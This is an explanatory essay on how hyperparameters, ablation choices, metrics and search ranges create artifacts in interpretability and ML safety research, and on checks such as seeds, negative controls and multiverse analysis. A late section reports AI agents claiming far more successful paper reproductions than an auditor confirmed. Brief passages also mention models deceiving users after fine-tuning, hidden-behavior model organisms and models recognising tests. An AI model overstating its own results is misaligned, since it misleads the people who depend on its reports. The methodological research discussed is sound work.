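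Each step involves choices. Researchers can corrupt the prompt by substituting a different landmark or by adding random noise to the original landmark's representation. They can ablate an activation by setting it to zero, to its mean over many similar prompts, or to its value on another prompt (resampling). They can ablate a component's whole output or only its connection to one later component. They also have to choose a metric.

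Two common metrics are the probability of the right answer and the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. They can rank components differently. Suppose the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the model considers only three next words. The logits here are invented:

| Run | Mary | John | them | Probability of "Mary" | Logit difference, Mary − John |
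|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5% | 0 |
| Patch component A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33.3% | 0 |
| Patch component B | 1 | −1 | 3 | 11.7% | 2 |
| Patch component C | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0.2% | −3 |

A is the most important component when measured by probability, with an effect of 29 percentage points compared with 7 for B, but it has no effect on the logit difference. A makes the model more likely to give a name, and B helps it choose the right one, so the better metric depends on which of these the researcher wants to explain. Component C, which works against the right answer, has the largest effect on the logit difference but the smallest on probability, because a probability of 4.5 percent can't fall by more than 4.5 points.

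### What changes with the method

Zhang and Nanda found a real component like C in a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had published. GPT-2 small uses this circuit of attention heads, the units of its attention mechanism, to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. Two of the heads lower the score of the right name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping names, which left the right name with an average probability of 3 percent. Patching one of the two heads lowered that probability by 2.2 points, but detection required a drop of 2.7 points, nearly the largest possible. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference instead.

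The type of corruption also mattered. Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise and argued from the results that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but no noticeable peak when they replaced the subject with a similar one. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. To test this, they restored a group of attention heads that normally signal which name GPT-2 small should avoid. This fully recovered the model's preference for the right name when the corruption was a swapped name, but only about half of it when the corruption was noise.

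They recommend swapping words and using the logit difference, but they don't dismiss every result obtained with noise. The results also give some support to the published circuit. The methods disagreed about which of its heads mattered, and each missed some, but every head listed as detected belonged to the circuit.

The circuit's faithfulness score is less secure. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit recovers 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the score with other reasonable methods:

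- Ablating connections instead of whole components raised it substantially. In the version that best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, clearly so for whole components.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only where the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.

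Even the order of the arithmetic can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. If we average first and then divide, the circuit recovers 89 percent of the full model's logit difference. If we divide first, it recovers 75 percent on one prompt and 200 percent on the other, for an average of 138 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by dividing first, and on a few prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100 percent can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

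Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and they don't conclude that one method is correct. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, so the circuit has to include the parts that make the model give a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to determine which name the model gives. Both scores can be accurate, but they measure performance on different tasks.

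Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from known code, so the true algorithm was available. One connection carried only the positions of the input characters. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, but resampling preserves it because positions are the same in every input. An earlier study had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit, then tested three automatic search methods that relied on resampling, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling as well, all three methods recovered it perfectly, which showed that the apparent mistakes came from the mismatch between ablation types.

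### Several circuits for one behavior

A network may also contain more than one circuit that meets the same standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If we ablate B, the output is still right, so A alone is a perfect circuit. B alone is also a perfect circuit, and so are both together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because A and B are equally small.

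A different intervention does distinguish the explanations. If we force A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1. If the circuit were B alone, the output would be 0, so only the explanation with both components fits. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal a backup.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible circuit explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. The activations in each circuit fit an average of about 536 different sequences of logic gates, for more than 45,000 explanations in total. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median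 number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so it is an easy test to pass. A circuit with an unnecessary connection also counts as a separate circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Language models have to do a great many tasks, so they may have less spare capacity. But no network in the experiments had exactly one explanation of this kind, so finding a circuit that works is poor evidence that it is the only one.

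The team discusses the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to change one behavior and can measure the result. It is much less reassuring for an auditor who disables the only dangerous circuit they found, because a second one could produce the same behavior.

### Rerunning an automated search

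Large models have too many connections for researchers to patch each one exactly, so automated methods estimate the effects from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is the basic version, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted runs. Both methods then combine each connection's estimates over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest estimated effects.

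Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuits change when researchers repeat the search. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either:

overlap = shared connections / all connections in the two circuits

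They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. With new prompts from the same generator, or with reworded prompts, the average overlap was about 0.8.

They trace the instability to variation in the scores. In exact patching on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and in EAP it often exceeded the mean. Averaging reduces this noise. Over 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 5 percent of the mean. The final step of selecting connections probably adds much of the instability, since a tiny change in score can move a borderline connection into or out of the circuit. The overlap measure weights all connections equally, so a changing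 circuit could still contain a stable core of important connections.

Changing the method had larger effects. The table below shows results for the instruction-tuned Llama model on a task where it must name a year later than the one in the prompt. The last column, calculated from the reported sizes and overlaps, compares each circuit with the team's reference circuit, in the first row.

| Estimation method | How scores are combined | Replacement value | Connections | Shared with the first circuit |
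|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Mean | 28 | 28 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Another prompt | 16 | 16 |
| EAP | Sum | Another prompt | 23 | 15 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | Sum | Another prompt | 17 | 4 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Median | Another prompt | 10 | 3 |

The second circuit has an overlap of only 0.57 with the first, but all 16 of its connections are also in the first, so the two differ only in how many connections they include. The last circuit has an overlap of 0.09 and differs in more than size, because 7 of its 10 connections are not in the first.

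All five circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of prompts. The model may have several circuits for this task, or even a poor circuit may match the model 80 percent of the time. The score of an empty circuit would help distinguish these explanations. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the circuits for this model had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Their low overlap, down to 0.07, therefore shows that the methods found different bad circuits, and it is weak evidence about circuits that work.

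### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because they deliberately didn't correct for the thousands of comparisons involved, a standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods, including SAEs, find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

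The paper proposes running the same analysis on B randomized copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If B is 100 and four random copies match the real network, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. The researchers applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat the random network significantly. As with SAEs, even a random network's activations contain information about the input words.

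The test can also support a finding. Earlier work reported that language models represent where places are. In the small model Pythia-160M, much of this information was already in the place names' representations before the first layer. Random layers degraded it, but the trained model's final layers did clearly better than random ones. So the model builds a spatial representation, but the usual comparison with guessing overstates how much of it comes from the layers.

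These experiments tested probes rather than circuits, so they don't show how often published circuits would fail the test. Passing the test also wouldn't show that a circuit is unique, because in the example with two copying components, A alone and B alone would both beat a random network.

### A benchmark with fixed choices

Researchers have responded to the variety of methods with a shared benchmark, *MIB* (2025), which scores circuits on public and private test sets. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used it, describes the metrics. Both use the logit difference to measure faithfulness, f, and calculate it for circuits containing different proportions, k, of the model's connections:

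CPR = area under f(k)

CMD = area between f(k) and 1

Using many sizes avoids an arbitrary cutoff for what belongs in the circuit. Using two metrics also separates two goals that a single faithfulness score mixes together. CPR suits a researcher looking for the parts that help the model succeed, while CMD suits one who wants to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes. For example, if a method leaves out heads that work against the right answer, f might be 1.5 at every size. CPR would then be 1.5, which looks excellent because higher is better, but CMD would be 0.5, which is poor because the ideal is zero.

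*MIB* takes its replacement values from a matched prompt with a different answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows the same rules to compare a newer method with earlier ones on Llama 3.1, and averages its results over three seeds. This makes the comparison between methods much fairer, but it doesn't test whether a circuit would survive another kind of ablation. The metrics also measure a circuit's behavior rather than its connections, so two methods can share the top score with circuits that have little in common.

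## Which checks catch an artifact, and what do they cost?

To find out whether a result depends on its settings, researchers have to change those settings, add controls or rescore the outputs. Some of these checks take almost no extra work, while others require five times as many training runs. Each check misses some errors, so a result that passes one may still be an artifact.

### Tune each arm separately

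Researchers who compare methods, models or datasets should sweep the learning rate, and any other setting likely to matter, separately for each one. Each sweep needs the same number of trials and a range wide enough that the best value isn't at the edge. Separate sweeps catch errors like using the same learning rate for every LoRA rank, which made low ranks look bad at subliminal learning.

Unequal tuning can make a method look better than the baseline by luck alone. Suppose a team tries five settings for its new method and runs the baseline once, and the six scores differ only by random noise. The best of five such runs scores, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the new method will appear to lead by 2.3 points on average. It will come out ahead five times in six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best.

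Giving both arms five trials removes this bias only if the arms are equally noisy. If one arm has a standard deviation of 10 points and the other 3, the best of five trials is on average 11.6 points above the mean in the first arm and 3.5 in the second. The noisier arm then looks about 8 points better even if both have the same mean.

In optimizer research, much of a reported gain can come from a badly tuned baseline. Developers of new optimizers had claimed that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimizers separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. None was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only 1.1 times as fast. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the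 GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which matches or exceeds the gains claimed for most of the new optimizers.

Sharing settings between optimizers didn't make the comparison fair either, because the Lion optimizer worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with 0.1. Soap's developers instead tuned their baseline separately, and Wen and colleagues found that Soap's claimed speedup was among the most accurate.

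An earlier example comes from adversarial training, which makes image classifiers more robust by training them on images altered to fool them. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that published methods used three different values of weight decay. For one network, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy on altered images by 7 points and barely changed accuracy on ordinary ones. They also retrained TRADES, a well-known improvement on the standard method. These are the percentages of images that the same type of network classified correctly under a strong set of attacks:

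| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| TRADES | 50.9 | 53.8 |

TRADES wins in both columns. But its developers used 0.0002, while a later team used 0.0005 for the standard method, and the standard method wins by 1.3 points when those two versions are compared. Benchmarks of the time found that the standard method, when stopped early, matched almost every proposed improvement. Some of those improvements may have been real but hidden by poor settings.

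In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) found that LSTMs, an older type of network, outperformed newer designs once hyperparameters were properly controlled.

Tuning each arm separately doesn't catch a flaw that affects every arm, such as a misleading metric. The result also depends on what researchers tune for. Feng and colleagues got different curves for some animals when they chose learning rates by held-out loss instead of by transfer strength.

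### Run enough seeds and show every run

To estimate how often an effect occurs, researchers have to repeat the whole training run with different seeds. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible success rates. If a share p of n runs succeeded, the 95 percent interval is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. When every run succeeds, the lower end is simply n/(n + 3.84).

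| Successful runs | 95 percent interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 35 of 35 | 90% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 81 of 300 | 22% to 32% |

An effect that appears in all three of a team's runs could still occur only half the time. A harmful behavior that never appears in ten runs could still have a rate of one in four. The last row is Ootani's grokking result at a weight decay of 0.01, where even 300 runs leave an uncertainty of 5 percentage points either way.

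If researchers train three models and collect 1,000 answers from each, they have measured those three models precisely, but they still have only three training runs. If they treat the 3,000 answers as independent, their confidence interval will be much narrower than the evidence supports.

Researchers should also plot each run instead of reporting only an average. Six runs that score 4, 5, 6, 94, 95 and 96 percent average 50 percent, although none scored near 50. The scores in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments also formed a low cluster and a high one.

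More training seeds can't make up for a poorly chosen learning rate. They also don't capture variation in the data. In subliminal learning, for example, ten students trained on the same set of number lists could agree closely and still differ from students trained on other sets.

### A budget for eight LoRA ranks

Tuning and repetition together can become expensive. Suppose a team wants to know how an effect changes across eight LoRA ranks, and each run takes one hour on an Nvidia H100 chip. At $2 an hour, the rate that Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, used to price replications by AI agents, the options are:

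| Design | Runs | Cost | Average inflation if all five rates are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learning rate, three seeds | 24 | $48 | None |
| Five rates with one seed, then two more seeds at the best rate | 56 | $112 | 0.39 standard deviations |
| Five rates with one seed, then three fresh seeds at the best rate | 64 | $128 | None |
| Five rates, three seeds each | 120 | $240 | 0.67 standard deviations |

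The design with the fewest runs repeats the mistake of using a shared learning rate. The 56-run design corrects it with less than half the runs of the full grid, but it introduces selection bias because the first seed at the best rate was selected partly by luck. If the rates are equally good, that seed's result is inflated by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and averaging it with two new seeds leaves a third of that inflation.

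The full grid doesn't solve this problem. Averaging three seeds reduces the noise at each learning rate, but choosing the best of five averages still favors a lucky one, and all three seeds contributed to the choice, so none is left to check it independently. The full grid does show how the effect varies across all five learning rates, so the team doesn't have to report only the best one.

Selection bias can also distort the comparison between ranks. If a rank works at only one of the five learning rates, that learning rate will be selected regardless of noise, so the rank's score is barely inflated. The score is inflated most when a rank works equally well at all five.

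The remedy is to choose the learning rate using the first runs and report results only from fresh seeds. Discarding the first seed in the 56-run design requires no extra runs but leaves only two seeds per rank. Restoring a third seed per rank takes eight more runs.

Another remedy is to choose the learning rate by a separate criterion, such as held-out loss. This needs no additional runs, but it removes the bias only if chance variation in that criterion is unrelated to chance variation in the effect. This assumption isn't always safe. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments on emergent misalignment, models with lower training loss also gave more misaligned answers.

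New seeds can't correct a bad choice of learning rate. If the best rate beats the runner-up by one standard deviation, comparing them on one seed each will rank them in the wrong order 24 percent of the time. When two rates are close, it makes sense to run the extra seeds at both.

### Score the same outputs in two ways

Researchers can catch jumps that come from the scoring rule by scoring the outputs they already have with two metrics. One matches the practical question, such as whether a whole cyberattack succeeded, and the other changes continuously, such as the probability of completing each step. If they saved the raw scores, they can also move the cutoff and recalculate the result without training anything.

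A second metric can also reveal a loss that barely shows up in the first. Pang and colleagues tested a version of adversarial training that stops the attack early, which makes the altered training images less difficult. In one configuration, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 82.5 to 86.6 percent, while accuracy under a ten-step attack fell only from 53.6 to 53.2 percent. But under a stronger set of four attacks, accuracy fell from 48.5 to 46.0 percent, so the network had become noticeably less robust.

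Two metrics can share a flaw, especially if both use the same judge model. A continuous metric can improve for an irrelevant reason, as the Brier score does when a model merely becomes less confident in its guesses. It therefore helps to calculate what a model with no ability would score on each metric.

### Run negative controls

A negative control repeats the experiment without the thing that supposedly causes the result. If the result remains, something else is producing it.

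| Control | What it removes | What may explain a result that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Everything the network learned | The input or the network's design |
| Shuffled labels | The link between examples and answers | An unbalanced test, or answers that leak into the input |
| Harmless data of the same length and format | The harmful content | Fine-tuning itself |

Training on shuffled labels gives a baseline for classifiers that predict a property such as honesty from a model's activations. If 90 percent of the examples are honest, a classifier trained on shuffled labels can score 90 percent by calling everything honest, so one that scores 92 percent after training on the true labels has learned very little.

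In fine-tuning experiments, models should train on the harmless data for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate as on the harmful data. The answers in both datasets should also be equally long, since a difference in length was enough to make models appear immune to emergent misalignment.

Checking a result against random weights takes little compute because researchers only have to repeat the analysis, as with the probes that did no better on BERT than on a randomized copy. A control dataset takes more because it adds a training run for every run in the main experiment. It would increase the 56-run design to 112 runs, although a team could reduce that number by running the control only where the effect is strongest.

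A control can rule out only explanations based on factors it shares with the experiment. For example, if only the harmful answers are rude, a comparison with harmless data of the same length can't show whether the effect comes from the harmful content or the tone. Random weights are also a weak baseline, so a feature that is absent from a random network may still describe the trained one poorly.

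### Match the strength of the effect before comparing mechanisms

Before comparing how well two kinds of training hide a behavior, researchers should adjust the training until both models show the behavior equally often, as Szablewski and colleagues did for their model organisms. When there is no behavior to match, researchers can match the training loss instead.

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) used a simple form of matching to study the claim that image classifiers do worse on new images when each training step uses a larger batch of examples. It compared only networks that had reached at least 99 percent accuracy on their training images, so that a network that had failed to learn wouldn't be mistaken for one that generalized badly. On two datasets, accuracy on new images held steady as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size.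 The paper found no consistent evidence that large batches are harmful in themselves.

This filter removed more than half of the 224 runs, because 9 failed to converge and another 115 missed the threshold. The remaining runs are suitable for comparing networks that have learned their training data, but they can't be used to measure how often a large batch prevents a network from learning it. Matching can hide an important effect if the treatment changes which runs qualify.

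Choosing a saved checkpoint from each run is a way to match the runs without new training. But a checkpoint from the middle of a run can differ from the model at the end, when the learning rate has usually fallen close to zero. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers could change several times as the learning rate fell. Matching finished runs is safer, though it may take several attempts per arm.

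### State and explore the range of settings

The check that takes the least work is to write down which settings the experiment varied, over what range, which it held fixed, and how the team chose the reported run. This lets readers see where a claim is untested, though it doesn't catch an artifact by itself. The description also has to be accurate. Salunkhe and colleagues selected 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, and for seven of them the released model card or configuration file contradicted a setting in the paper.

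Other researchers can then rerun the experiment across the range of hyperparameters. Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, replicated three earlier studies of what language models learn about language, varying the hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some of the conclusions and even reversed the ranking of models. They warn that earlier work may have attributed results to the type of model that actually came from how well it was trained, and they recommend reporting how performance varies across configurations. Other conclusions held, so the replication is a reason to test such studies rather than dismiss them all.

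Multiverse analysis is a systematic version of this check. It comes from psychology, where researchers listed the reasonable choices in a study and repeated the analysis for every combination. Neural networks have too many combinations for that, so Bell and colleagues proposed the following procedure:

1. Choose a range for each setting and a score that represents the claim, such as the difference in accuracy between two methods.
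2. Run the experiment at points spread evenly over these ranges.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untested settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. Run the experiment where a new result would most reduce the total uncertainty, and refit the model.
5. Repeat until the evidence is clear.

An ordinary search for the best configuration mostly tests promising settings and tries few others. In a small example with two hyperparameters, such a search suggested a single good region. An exploratory search with the same number of runs showed that this region was part of a long plateau, so many other combinations worked about as well.

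Bell and colleagues applied the method to a dispute about whether SGD with momentum trains image classifiers better than Adam. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, while Adam did better below about 0.001. The learning rate accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the difference between them. Adam's ε, a constant added to a denominator to avoid division by zero, had almost no effect.

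Both conclusions depend on how the team defined the search. SGD and Adam had the same learning rate at each point, so the map compares them at a shared rate, not after separate tuning. The search also included no ε above 0.0001. When Cooper and colleagues studied the same dispute, their search for good values of ε ended between 10^10 and 10^12. At such values, ε swamps the term that adjusts the step for each weight, so Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum. They found the two performed about equally well. A multiverse analysis that searches too narrow a range can therefore produce a finding that holds only within that range.

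Bell and colleagues used 1,138 hours of GPU time for all their experiments, at a cost of about $775. They trained only one network at each point, so their method doesn't replace repeating runs with different seeds.

### When can a search mislead us?

Cooper and colleagues formalized this problem by imagining a demon who wants to deceive us about which of two algorithms is better. The demon can choose the search ranges and seeds, run as many searches as fit within a compute budget t, and delete any results it doesn't like. We then draw a conclusion from the remaining results.

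Let p be the statement that algorithm J beats algorithm K. Write Bp for "we conclude p", and ◇_t Bp for "the demon could reliably make us conclude p within budget t". Our way of drawing conclusions is safe from deception if

¬(◇_t Bp ∧ ◇_t B¬p)

The condition is that the demon can't lead us to whichever conclusion it chooses. The original comparison of SGD and Adam fails this condition, because a search with the default ε favors SGD, while a search that tunes ε finds no advantage for SGD. Statistical tests don't solve the problem, since each search can give a significant result within its own range.

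The paper's defense is to run a large random search, split it into R groups of K trials, and draw a conclusion only if every group supports it. This is guaranteed to work if

R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

Here γ limits how much the permitted searches can differ. No setting may be more than e^γ times as likely to come up in one search as in another. Suppose the demon can run 1,000 trials and each group has 10. With γ = 0.1, which allows a difference of about 11 percent, the defense needs 17 groups, or 170 trials. With γ = 1, which allows a factor of 2.7, it needs almost 15,000 trials. The guarantee is therefore practical only when people already nearly agree on where to search, and in many disputes they don't.

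In practice, Cooper and colleagues used a looser version. They ran 200 trials for each optimizer, repeatedly drew small samples from them, and recorded the conclusion that each sample supported. SGD failed to beat Adam in 79 percent of the samples. That is enough to conclude that SGD isn't better if the required agreement is 75 percent, but not if it is 80 percent. This percentage measures how consistent the search results are, so it can't reveal an error that all the trials share.

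### Are sweeps unaffordable for the largest models?

Most experiments on subliminal learning, emergent misalignment and model organisms use fine-tuning, often on models that fit on a few chips. Nobody can pretrain a frontier model 120 times, but that doesn't justify comparing conditions without tuning hyperparameters in these smaller experiments.

For pretraining, researchers can tune small models and extrapolate. Wen and colleagues first swept every hyperparameter on small models, then continued with only those whose best value changed with model size or the amount of data. They fitted each of these to

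h(N, D) = αN^(−A)D^(−B) + β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. If A is 0.3 and both B and β are zero, a model ten times larger needs half the learning rate. They tested the extrapolation with a full sweep for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found.

That test covers one optimizer at a model size far below the frontier. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a law for predicting the best hyperparameters of large models, but *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports results that challenge μTransfer, a widely used method for carrying settings from small models to large ones. Extrapolated settings are much better than arbitrary ones, but a small difference between two large models could still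 come from an error in the extrapolation. A team that can do only one run should limit its claim to that configuration.

### Does an existence claim need any of this?

A team claiming only that an effect exists doesn't need a sweep, but it still needs to show that the effect is real in its one configuration. If a team tests 100 configurations and each has a 1 percent chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent even if the effect never occurs.

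The team can check whether an effect appeared by luck by testing the same trained model again on new questions. This requires no training, and a lucky result will probably disappear. Retraining with a new seed is a worse test, because a real effect that occurs in one run in twenty would usually not reappear. The team should also run a negative control, since a broken model can produce strange answers every time.

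An existence claim is more useful as a warning than as a reassurance. If one model deceives its users after ordinary fine-tuning, developers have a reason to look for deception in others. But they have very little reason to rely on a safety method that has only been shown to remove deception from one model at one learning rate. They also need evidence about how often the method works, which requires both multiple seeds and a hyperparameter sweep.

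### Can AI agents run the checks?

Researchers have always had little incentive to repeat other people's experiments, but AI agents have made doing so much cheaper. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, August 2026) reports on a 19-day challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test 2,226 papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, were to identify a paper's major claims and try to reproduce them. At least one claim held up in 51 percent of the papers, and 23 percent had at least one claim that an agent's results contradicted or put in dispute. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so one agent's failure to reproduce a claim is weak evidence against it.

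Salunkhe and colleagues measured how reliable such agents are by having four models each try to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers. When the authors had released their code, data and trained weights, the best agent succeeded on 41 percent of papers. The best rate was 27 percent without the weights and 15 percent without the code. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. The benchmark didn't include any model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and stronger agents would probably do better.

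The agents judged their own results poorly, claiming 128 successes when a separate auditing model confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 and had 10, while another claimed 19 and had 27. In 76 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a number outside the permitted range. With one run each, Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was a subtle mistake or ordinary variation between seeds and machines.

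Reproducing a result doesn't catch most hyperparameter artifacts. An agent that uses the original learning rate should get the original result, including any artifact in it. Something similar probably happened when Du and Chung's agents rediscovered the inverted U in subliminal learning. To catch such an artifact, an agent has to change the settings.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes agents that examine the code of interpretability studies and test whether the findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task. In 30 studies by people and AI agents, the agents found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, wants to rerun its replications whenever a new model comes out. It estimates a cost of up to $5,000 per paper and says that adding a model to a finished replication takes a single command. However,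 newer models may have read about an experiment in their training data and recognize it as a test.

Letting AI agents choose the settings introduces a new source of variation. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that AI analysts given the same dataset and hypothesis disagreed about as much as human analysts do. Their conclusions also shifted with the choice of model and the persona in the prompt, even when the analysis was methodologically sound. Someone could therefore get the answer they want by choosing the right agent, just as they could by choosing the right hyperparameter search range. As a safeguard, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) proposes that agents list the possible analysis choices and screen them for validity before anyone sees a result.

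Using many agents doesn't guarantee independent checks either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and that these mistakes may be harder to spot than human ones. Ten copies of one agent that all choose the same learning rate provide little more evidence than one copy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that several teams should try to break a safety claim before anyone relies on it. Their attempts are more useful if the teams use different models and choose their search ranges separately.
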